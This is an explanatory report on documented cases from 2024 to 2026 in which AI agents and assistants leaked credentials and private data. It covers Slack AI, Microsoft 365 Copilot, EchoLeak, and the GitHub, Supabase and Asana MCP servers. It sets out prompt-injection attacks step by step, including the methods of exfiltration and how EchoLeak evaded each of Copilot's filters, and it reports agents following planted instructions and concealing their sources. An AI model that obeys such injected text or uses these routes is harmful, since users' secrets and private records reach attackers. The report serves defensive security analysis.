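# AI agents that exposed credentials and private data despite access controls: documented cases, 2024 to 2026

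## How agents come to hold secrets, and what is meant to protect them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can open files, run commands on a computer or call online services, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next one. Agents write code, search company documents and mail, and run routine software jobs. In doing this work, they can encounter private data, such as customer records and internal messages, as well as credentials. Credentials, also called secrets, are the passwords, keys and tokens that give whoever holds them access to a system.

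Users and companies rely on access controls to stop an agent from reading that material or passing it on. From 2024 onwards, researchers and affected companies documented cases in which those controls did less than their users expected. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). CISA's notice lists privilege escalation (a program gaining rights that nobody meant it to have) and gaps in accountability among the risks.

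### Why an agent has its user's access

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when a user asks it to fix failing tests, the model might run the tests, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The user doesn't specify these files or commands, and nobody can list in advance which ones the job will need, so the agent starts with access to every file in the project folder and any command that the user could run.

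A program normally runs with the rights of the user account that started it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a coding agent on a personal laptop therefore has the same access as its user, including access to stored logins. Security researchers call this ambient authority. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes it for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. An installed skill can reach cloud login files, the network and environment variables (settings, often including keys, that the operating system passes to a running program) without anyone approving access to each credential.

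*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that every tool process and sub-agent also inherited the agent's credentials, as did every MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent with keys in its environment variables. Any command the agent runs receives the keys, and a command that contacts an outside server can send them there. Credentials can be inherited and exposed in these ways through ordinary behaviour, without a software flaw.

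### How a file reaches the model provider

A model's context is the text it works on. In Claude Code, the context holds the conversation, the contents of files the agent has opened and the output of commands it has run. With a hosted model, this text leaves the user's machine. Claude Code runs locally but, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, exchanges prompts and outputs with the model over the network. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the provider has to process it in readable form.

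If a command prints a password, the agent sends it to the model provider with its next request, even if the user never pasted it in and the agent was not looking for it.

### The controls and who enforces them

The weakest control is a written instruction, such as a line in the project's standing notes telling the agent to leave a certain file alone. It works only if the model follows it. Anthropic states that such instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. Detailed instructions from early in a long session may also be lost, because Claude Code condenses the conversation when the context fills up.

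The agent's own software enforces ignore files and deny rules. An ignore file lists files that a tool should skip, and a deny rule makes the software refuse a given action, such as reading a named file. Both work only in software that checks them. Git, the program that tracks versions of code, uses the common .gitignore file to keep files out of the saved history, but this does not by itself stop anything from reading them. Claude Code ignores a file named .claudeignore, so listing a secret file there does not protect it. A deny rule on reading covers Claude Code's built-in file tools and the file commands that it recognises, but not a folder-wide search that never names the file or a script that opens the file itself.

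A permission prompt leaves the decision to the user. Claude Code shows the command it is about to run with a short description, and the user can allow it once, allow it from then on, or refuse. The user sees the command but not what it will print, and Anthropic notes that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can. If the user allows a command from then on, Claude Code saves the approval in a settings file in the project. It keeps this file out of Git's history through global settings that apply only to that computer. Recent versions start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews most actions instead of the user.

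Remote services also enforce limits. Token scope determines which resources and actions an access token allows, and repository visibility determines whether a code repository is public or private. These checks run on the service's own servers, so they apply whatever happens on the user's laptop. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, for instance, the code-hosting service GitHub applies the repository's rules to decide which branches (parallel versions of the code) the agent may update. If the user's access can bypass a rule, however, the agent's can too. The usual problem with tokens is that they allow too much. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that permissions should follow the task, so that an agent fixing a failing test does not also get write access to the build pipeline (the automated jobs that test and release software). It also recommends short-lived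 credentials for each operation instead of long-lived ones.

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits access to files and the network. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, permission rules act inside the Claude Code process before a tool runs, while the sandbox's limits hold regardless of what a command does. Anthropic's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell (terminal) commands and the processes they start. File tools and local MCP servers run outside it. Even with the sandbox on, commands can by default read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and users must name each file or variable they want to protect. If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

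### A failing test and a .env file

Suppose a project folder contains an environment file (.env), a plain text file where developers keep settings and credentials. This one holds the key to an email-sending service. A test fails because the service rejects a request, and the developer asks the agent to fix it. The key can enter the agent's context in at least four ways. The table shows what three of the controls do in each case when used alone, based on Claude Code's documented behaviour in the mode where the user answers the prompts.

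| How the key enters the context | Deny rule on reading .env | Permission prompt | Sandbox set to block .env |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens .env with its built-in file tool | Blocks it | None appears for files inside the project | Does not apply |
| A shell command prints .env by name | Blocks it if the software recognises the command | None appears for common read-only commands | Blocks it |
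| A shell search through the folder returns the line with the key | Does not apply | None appears | Blocks it |
| The test program loads .env and prints the key in its error message | Does not apply | Appears, but shows only the test command | Blocks the read, and the test may then fail for a new reason |

The deny rule and the sandbox each cover cases the other misses, and when both are on, Claude Code adds the paths in its deny rules to the sandbox's list of blocked paths. A written instruction not to open .env might prevent the first two routes but not the last, because the agent has to run the test to do its job and would receive the key in the output even if it obeyed the instruction.

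That last route is also the hardest to close without breaking the test, which needs the key. Anthropic's sandbox has an option for this called masking. On Linux, the test program receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real key in requests to approved addresses, so an error message printed by the program would contain only the placeholder. On macOS, the same setting makes the file unreadable. On both systems, the user has to set up masking beforehand.

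Limiting a token's scope blocks none of the four routes, but it limits the damage if the key leaks. A key that can only send test messages can do less harm than one that can write to every customer in the company's name. Repository visibility matters if the agent copies the error message into a code comment or a description of its changes, because colleagues can then read the key in a private repository and anyone can read it in a public one. The .gitignore file doesn't prevent this, since it excludes the .env file but not text copied from it.

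### Reading, keeping and outside access

Accounts of such cases often merge three events: the agent reads a secret, the secret is stored in a record, and an outsider can get it. When an agent reads a secret, the secret enters the model's context and, if the model is hosted, reaches the provider's servers. Retention depends on settings that few users look at. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to an unencrypted session record on the user's computer, where it stays for 30 days by default. On its servers, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days as standard, and consumers' data for five years if they let the company use it to improve its models. An outsider is anyone other than the user, the employer and the provider, and could get the secret if, for instance, the agent posted it on a public page.

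A key can stay in a session record for a month without reaching a stranger, or reach one within seconds without leaving a lasting record. Rotating the key, which means replacing it with a new one, stops all leaked copies from working, whereas deleting the record leaves them usable.

### Prompt injection

None of the four routes needs an attacker. Attackers usually use prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a project's documentation, so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. David C explains why this may never be completely fixed in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from everything before it, and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.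 The post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term goes back to Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a privileged program that gets its authority from two sources and cannot keep them separate. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies it to coding agents, where the two sources are the person who installed the agent and whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved.

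How often indirect prompt injection works depends on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and the competitors saw more of the agent's situation than a real attacker normally would. Still, 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, and attacks kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate as attempts continued.

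A successful injection does the most harm when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) discusses this alongside a rule from Meta that allows an agent working without human approval to have at most two of the three. If its commands can reach the internet, the agent in the .env example has all three as soon as it reads documentation written by a stranger.

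### Judging the evidence

Evidence about these failures comes in three grades. In a demonstration, researchers showed that a failure could happen, usually with their own accounts and data. In an exposure, somebody found real data where outsiders could get it. A confirmed loss requires evidence that someone took the data. Some exposures may be losses that no one can now prove because nobody kept access logs.

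The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly distinguishes an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to it. Most demonstrations are hazards. An exposure of personal data may already be an incident, because the OECD's list of harms includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts these definitions and sorts the causes of a failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors are features of the situation, such as a planted instruction or a tool with more access than the task needs. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. A failure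 usually has causes in more than one group, and each calls for a different repair.

EchoLeak was a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email draw out confidential data. Public advisories showed that the assistant's filters had missed both the hidden instructions and the outgoing data, but not whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to determine which happened, and a record of what Microsoft changed to check its fix.

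Ezell and colleagues ask that a report include enough detail for others to judge it, namely the exact version of the model and system, the relevant parts of the activity log with sensitive details removed, and, for each tool, its version, what it let the agent do, what it gave access to and which credentials it required. In a credential case, readers also need to know which control was switched on and with what settings, who could reach the data and for how long, and when the owner rotated the credential. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep complete logs for investigators, but a complete log of a session that involved a secret contains the secret.

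Many of the published findings come from firms that sell protection against the problem they measure. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, but a firm's figures need a stated method: what it counted, over what period, how it removed duplicates and whether the credentials still worked. The prompt injection competition run by the security firm Gray Swan AI shows how much a success rate can depend on what is counted. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The researchers openly reported the basis for the lower figure and described their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not as a rate of attacks in the real world.

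## 2024: workplace assistants that searched private messages and mail

The earliest of these cases involved assistants that answer questions from a company's messages, mail and files. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the material that employee has permission to open and adds the passages it finds to the model's context, and the model uses them to write an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Because the search checks permissions, documents the employee cannot open stay out of the answer. In August 2024, two disclosures showed how an attacker could get private data out of such a system without bypassing that check.

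### Slack AI

Slack is a workplace messaging service where users talk in channels, some open to everyone in the company's workspace and some private. Slack AI let users ask questions about these conversations in ordinary language. It searched the user's private channels and all public ones, including those the user had never joined.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack that the security firm demonstrated with its own accounts. A user had stored a key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but could not open that channel. The attack had four steps:

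1. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a message there. It looked like an entry about the key, but it told the model to answer with an error notice and a link, and to add the real key to the link's address.
2. The user asked Slack AI for the key. The search found both the private message and the attacker's public one, and both entered the model's context.
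3. The model followed the attacker's instruction. The user saw an error notice with a link for logging in again.
4. The user clicked the link. The browser sent the whole address, including the key, to the attacker's server, where the attacker could read it in the logs.

The attacker never saw the private channel. The user's search also returned other messages about keys, so PromptArmor inferred that an attacker might not have to name the secret.

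The victim would have struggled to work out what had happened. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but here it cited only the user's own private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, Slack AI put a phishing link in a summary of a colleague's messages and did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random.

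PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024, the same day Slack extended the assistant's search to uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. PromptArmor argued that an attacker might no longer need an account, because an employee could download a document with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. The firm thought this highly likely to work but had not tested it, because its tests ended before the change.

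Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which every member of a workspace can search, and that this was "intended behavior". Slack described public channels accurately but did not address the key, which PromptArmor had put in a private channel. PromptArmor then published its findings. On 21 August, Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch the day before and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, but it did not explain what the patch changed.

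Slack described the attack as phishing by someone who already had an account in the workspace. As in ordinary phishing, the user had to click a link. But phishing victims usually have to type in the secret, and here the link's address already contained it.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a user's mail, documents and chats. An attacker with no account at the company could therefore get text to the assistant by emailing an employee whose address they knew.

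Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack that began with an email containing instructions for Copilot to search for other messages. A shared document would also have worked. When the user asked Copilot to process the email, Copilot ran the search without asking the user. It then wrote what it had found into the address of a link in invisible characters, so the link looked harmless. If the user clicked the link, the hidden text went to the attacker's server. Rehberger demonstrated this with sales figures and one-time Slack login codes.

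In PromptArmor's attack, the user's own question had brought the secret into the context. Rehberger put search instructions for Copilot in the attacker's email, so the stolen data could be unrelated to the user's request.

Rehberger first reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. On 10 February he sent a demonstration of the full attack, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. In April Microsoft asked him to wait until the end of May, and it was still working on a fix in mid-May. By early July his demonstration had stopped working. He presented the attack at a conference on 24 August.

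He had recommended that Copilot not display hidden characters or, ideally, clickable links, and that it not run searches automatically because of text it had read. He could see that links no longer appeared in its answers, but Microsoft did not respond when he asked for details of the fix. Prompt injection remained possible. In the same month, Michael Bargury showed a separate data theft from Copilot at the DEF CON security conference. Willison reports in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that this attack also started when a user asked for a summary of an email containing hidden text.

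### Why the permission checks passed

The permission checks in both products worked correctly. The Slack user was allowed to read the key, the Copilot user was allowed to read the login codes, and both were allowed to read the attacker's message. The software checked each item separately, as it would have if the user had opened it by hand.

The danger came from putting an attacker's message in the same context as another person's private data, because the model could take the message as an instruction. The permission systems recorded who could read a message but had no rule about whether one person's message could direct how the assistant used another person's data.

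The two products also did not check where an answer could send data. A link in an answer shown to an authorised user can still carry text elsewhere. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, explains that the private data travelled in the query string, the part of a web address that passes extra information to a server. The software checked access only when it read the data, and that check could not prevent the leak.

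Tighter permissions would have reduced what an attacker could reach, but an assistant that answers questions about someone's mail has to be able to read it. The same weakness appeared with private code in the GitHub MCP case of May 2025.

### EchoLeak

Both attacks from 2024 needed the user to click a link, but EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, did not. Researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, published it in June 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked, starting with a single email from outside the company.

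The user still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on routine subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the attacker's instructions in each. A question on any of these subjects could then bring the instructions into Copilot's context.

By this time, Microsoft had several defences in place. Ravia explains how the attack got past each of them:

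| Defence | What it was meant to do | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection filter | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside websites from answers | The filter did not recognise an alternative way of writing a link |
| Browser rule on images | Load images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch content from other servers |
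| Source references | Show which messages Copilot had used | The email told its reader never to refer to it |

The image made the click unnecessary because browsers load images automatically. Copilot only had to display an image whose address contained the private data. The browser requested the image from the approved Teams address, which passed the request on to the attacker's server. Rehberger had reported a similar problem with images in Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft assistant, in 2023, and Microsoft had fixed it there.

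Ravia calls the fault an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Anything in the context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim Security had a commercial interest in the finding because it sold a product against scope violations, but Microsoft also considered the flaw serious enough to fix.

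Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none either. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration, although it worked against a product in everyday use.

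In June 2026, after the fixes, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which Windows Central describes as another way to steal company data through Copilot. It was one of three Copilot flaws that Varonis found that year. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that a single link could trigger each one.

Microsoft also added a setting that keeps email from outside the organisation out of Copilot's answers. A notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, lists a rollout planned for June to August 2026. The setting is off by default. Turning it on would exclude an email like the one in EchoLeak, but also genuine mail from customers and suppliers.

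### Confidential mail in Copilot's answers

In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a fault that involved no attacker. Employees can mark an email or file in Microsoft 365 with a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". Administrators can then set up a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from using items with that label in its answers.

The policy adds a second test to the permission check. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without such policies, Copilot processes every document the user can access, whatever its classification. An intruder who took over an employee's account could then use Copilot to find the company's most sensitive material.

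The policy had gaps even when it worked. Microsoft extended it to email in the summer of 2025, but only for messages sent on or after 1 January of that year, as described in *MC1088731* (2025), a notice to administrators. The policy at first covered only files stored in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage services, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*. A later update added files on the user's own computer.

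Users could easily overestimate what the label did. A policy from the NHS, Britain's health service, tells staff that Copilot can access everything they have permission to view except material labelled "Official Sensitive", and advises them to put this label on all confidential information.

An administrator whose organisation was affected describes the fault in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers reported it on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324. A code error let Copilot Chat use emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even though they had confidential labels. Other folders did not seem to be affected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

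The administrator learned of the fault only when a reader mentioned it in a comment, after the fix had arrived. In a test with a labelled email about an invented project, Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content. The administrator pointed out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to include when testing such a policy, since confidential messages regularly end up there.

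According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, but that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. The first point is correct as far as permissions go, because the users had written these emails themselves. But organisations had set up the policy to restrict Copilot more tightly than the employee. The emails had the correct label, which the policy named, but the software did not enforce the policy in two folders.

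The case is a confirmed control failure, but no evidence has emerged that an outsider obtained any of this mail. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices did not include the date the error entered the code, the number of organisations it affected or the number of emails Copilot processed.

A label policy also cannot protect an item that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft is planning a control for Cowork, another of its AI assistants. The control would exclude files and emails that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive, even if they have no label. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

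## May to July 2025: tool servers that let private data cross boundaries

Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot came with their data sources already connected. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which let users connect an agent to services they chose.

Between May and July 2025, researchers and one vendor disclosed problems with three MCP servers, one each for GitHub, the database company Supabase, and Asana, which sells work-management software. In the GitHub and Supabase cases, an attacker's text steered an agent that held someone else's access. The Asana server itself had a flaw that could show one company's data to another without any attacker.

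### What an MCP server does and whose access it uses

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) divides an MCP setup into three parts. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop. A client inside the host sends the agent's requests for actions to a server, which carries them out.

If a user asks which bugs are open in a project, the model chooses a tool that lists them and fills in the project's name. The client passes the request to the server, the server queries GitHub, and the reply enters the model's context. The server receives only the tool's name and the details the model filled in, not the user's original question.

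The server needs a credential to reach private repositories. In July 2025, GitHub instructed users to put a personal access token in the server's configuration. GitHub treats a request carrying this token as coming from the user who created it, within the scope that user chose. GitHub advertises that an agent can use the server to work across any repository the user can access. The configuration can also leak the token. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found nine GitHub tokens among 5,659 published configurations.

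When an agent opens a private file this way, GitHub receives a valid request from the account owner. It cannot tell whether the owner wanted the file or a stranger's message led the model to request it. According to the protocol's specification, the host must get the user's consent before any tool runs, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy bases the term on an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in a protected system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the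 compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the pattern by four conditions: a user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right as a result. The definition does not require intent, so it also covers accidents.

An agent with its user's token can easily become a confused deputy, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out some differences from the compiler in Hardy's original example. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on how its context is worded. Authority may also pass from a person to an agent, a sub-agent and an outside service, and limits on it can be lost along the way. In one example, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one of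 the emails asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

The attacker in this example only has to send an email that the agent will read while working for someone else, whereas Hardy's user had to run the compiler.

### GitHub: from a public issue to private repositories

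On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security firm Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. In their example, a developer with both public and private repositories has connected Claude Desktop to their GitHub account. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a bug report or a request) in a public repository.

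The researchers set up a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private ones containing personal information about its owner. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository. It said the author deserved more recognition and asked for a section about them in the readme, the project's introductory page. The section was to draw on the author's other repositories and list them.
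2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the project's issues and address them.
3. The agent read the attacker's issue and used the owner's access to open the private repositories.
4. The agent put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change that others can review, in the public repository.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the information did not end up in the readme, but anyone could read the pull request. Developers normally review pull requests to keep unwanted changes out of a project, but here the review came too late because opening the pull request had already published the data.

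No password or key leaked in the demonstration, although a key in one of the private files could have leaked the same way. The attack text was fairly simple and in plain language. Invariant Labs says that many off-the-shelf detectors miss this kind of attack, but it gives no figures and sells a competing product. The demonstration proves that the attack could work against a leading model of the time, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed.

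#### Why the finders did not call it a server bug

Invariant Labs calls this pattern a toxic agent flow, in which an indirect prompt injection sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls. Earlier attacks on MCP had relied on tampering with a tool's description or code, but this attacker left the tools unchanged. The server correctly fetched a public issue, opened files that its token covered and created a pull request. The harm came from the combination of these actions, so no single request revealed it.

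For this reason, the researchers called the problem architectural and said that GitHub alone could not solve it by patching the server. Other models or MCP clients could be vulnerable to the same attack. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also describes every part as working as designed.

The server's design still mattered. GitHub had put tools for reading strangers' text, reading private code and publishing changes into one package. It could not make the model reliably distinguish the owner's request from the attacker's, but it could change which tools were available together.

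#### "Always allow"

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call. A careful user could have stopped the attack when the agent, which was supposed to be working on a Pacman game, asked to read an unrelated private repository. A user who read the proposed text could also have stopped it when the agent asked to create the pull request.

Invariant Labs says, without giving a figure, that many users instead choose "Always allow" and stop watching individual actions. DevClass explains that they might do this because checking every call becomes burdensome when an agent makes many, and the check protects users only if they read the details each time. An agent working through a list of bugs may make dozens of harmless requests before a harmful one.

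#### What GitHub changed

GitHub added several protections over the following months. In August 2025, its hosted version of the server began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets (GitHub, 2025). It blocks calls that contain secrets by default, though the user can usually choose to proceed. This could stop an agent from pasting a key into a public pull request, but it would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary and a moving plan are not credentials. GitHub acknowledged that the feature does not prevent leaks of other private data.

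In December, GitHub (2025) introduced two further measures. By default, the server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. The issue in the demonstration used visible text, so this filter would have removed nothing from it.

The other measure, lockdown mode, addresses the problem more directly. In public repositories, it returns an error when the agent tries to read an issue or pull request whose author lacks push access (the right to change the code directly). It also leaves out comments from people without that access. Users have to turn it on.

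Lockdown mode has a considerable drawback for open-source projects, where many bug reports come from people without push access. DevClass had called an early proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" because it would hide many useful contributions. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows lists cases when a project may need to turn lockdown off, including sorting new issues and detecting spam. The demonstration's request to address the issues in a public project is also hard to fulfil if the agent can read only issues written by the project's own team.

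According to the security firm Aikido (2026), in server versions up to 1.0.2 the mode could wrongly identify someone as having push access and let their text through. Version 1.0.3 fixed this.

### Supabase: a support ticket and an all-powerful database role

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps. A developer can use row-level security to set which rows of a table each user may see or change, so that a customer can read only their own support tickets.

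In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how an agent could carry data past these rules. Willison (2025) quotes its account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to the database through Supabase's MCP server. The agent used the service_role role, which is exempt from row-level security.

Pomerium, another security vendor, compares the access each party had. The attacker, a customer, could only create a ticket and add messages to it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The developer's agent could run any query on any table.

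The customer wrote a ticket telling the agent to read a table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services, and copy its contents into the ticket. When the developer asked to see the latest tickets, the agent read the message and could follow the instructions. The tokens then appeared as a new message in the ticket, where the customer was allowed to read them.

The support worker could have read the same message without putting the tokens at risk, because that role had no access to them. The message became dangerous when an agent with much wider access read it. In the GitHub case, the agent used the access of the repositories' owner, who could at least have expected it to see private code. In this case, the agent was doing a routine task, listing tickets, with rights the task did not need.

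#### Supabase's reply

Supabase said in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025) that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said remained fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server in this case had operated with higher privileges.

Both sides described the same arrangement. The database applied its rules to every role subject to them, but service_role was exempt. MCP did not break the rules, but rules a developer had written to protect the token table would not have stopped this agent. The evidence for this is still limited to a demonstration.

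Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any commands in the data. It had also tested the warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers, which are models that flag dangerous content. Under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong" in its post, the company wrote that these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data (real customers' live data) and to use a test database or anonymised records instead. According to the post, though, people who build software mainly by instructing an AI often have no separate test database and develop on the live one. Supabase's documentation now describes the server as only for development and testing. Following this advice would have protected the tokens, but it would also have stopped the developer from using the agent to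 look at real customers' tickets.

In June 2025, Willison described a similar attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work. The server could read issues submitted by the public, access private data and post replies where the attacker could see them.

### Asana: a fault between customers

Companies use Asana to plan projects and assign tasks, and many companies' data is stored on the same service. Each company's data is kept separate, which is called tenant isolation, so an employee of one company normally cannot open another company's projects, whatever software they use.

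Asana released its MCP server as an experimental beta on 1 May 2025. The server let AI assistants look up Asana data for employees, such as a project's status. A bug, apparently present from the first day, could give users data from other organisations. Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed information to "other Asana MCP users", according to a notice quoted by the security firm UpGuard (2025). The exposure was limited to the projects, teams, tasks and other items within an MCP user's permissions.

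Asana discovered the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. The public status page, which IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) copied, described the outage from 5 June as maintenance and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Asana notified potentially affected customers the same day, 12 days after discovering the bug. The server returned on 17 June, but customers had to reconnect by hand because Asana had reset all connections.

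An Asana spokesperson did not answer when Lyons, a reporter for The Register, asked how many customers were affected. UpGuard found no indication that an attacker had used the bug or that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana let customers request logs of their MCP use. It also asked them to review what they had accessed and delete anything that belonged to someone else, so the clean-up depended partly on the people who might have received the data.

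The Asana case involved real customers and a fault that lasted about five weeks, whereas the GitHub and Supabase cases were demonstrations. Asana confirmed the fault, but nobody has shown publicly that a particular record reached the wrong company, so the case is best described as a possible exposure.

#### How a server can mix up its users

Asana has not explained the coding error, and Lyons noted that the company's incident report gave no details. Research on other servers shows how such mix-ups can happen.

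According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), many MCP servers check authorisation once and then keep the resulting credentials or access for later requests. This is harmless if the server has only one user, but if several people or agents can reach it, the server may carry out a second caller's request with the first caller's access, without checking again who is asking.

A fault of this kind later appeared in GitHub's lockdown mode, a protection against one type of leak. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes how a server shared by several people over a network stored the first user's connection to GitHub and used it for every later user's lockdown checks.

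### Testing the lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June 2025, Willison (2025) fully described the combination he had already recognised in the GitHub attack: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

Each of the three abilities is common and useful on its own. An agent that summarises web pages has to read strangers' text, and an agent that answers questions about a company's code has to read that code. Willison was originally concerned that users would combine separate MCP servers, one with private data and another with untrusted text, without noticing what the combination made possible. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he observed that GitHub's server had all three abilities by itself.

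An agent can leak data through features that don't look like channels for sending it. Loading an image or showing a link can be enough, as in the Copilot and Slack AI attacks. In the GitHub and Supabase cases, the data left through ordinary functions of the service, which were creating a pull request on GitHub and adding a message to a ticket in Supabase.

| | GitHub | Supabase | Asana |
|---|---|---|---|
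| Private data | The owner's private repositories | A table of integration tokens | Projects, tasks and other items of other organisations |
| Untrusted text | An issue written by a stranger | A customer's support ticket | Not needed |
| Way out | A pull request in a public repository | A new message in the ticket | Not needed: the server itself could give data to the wrong user |
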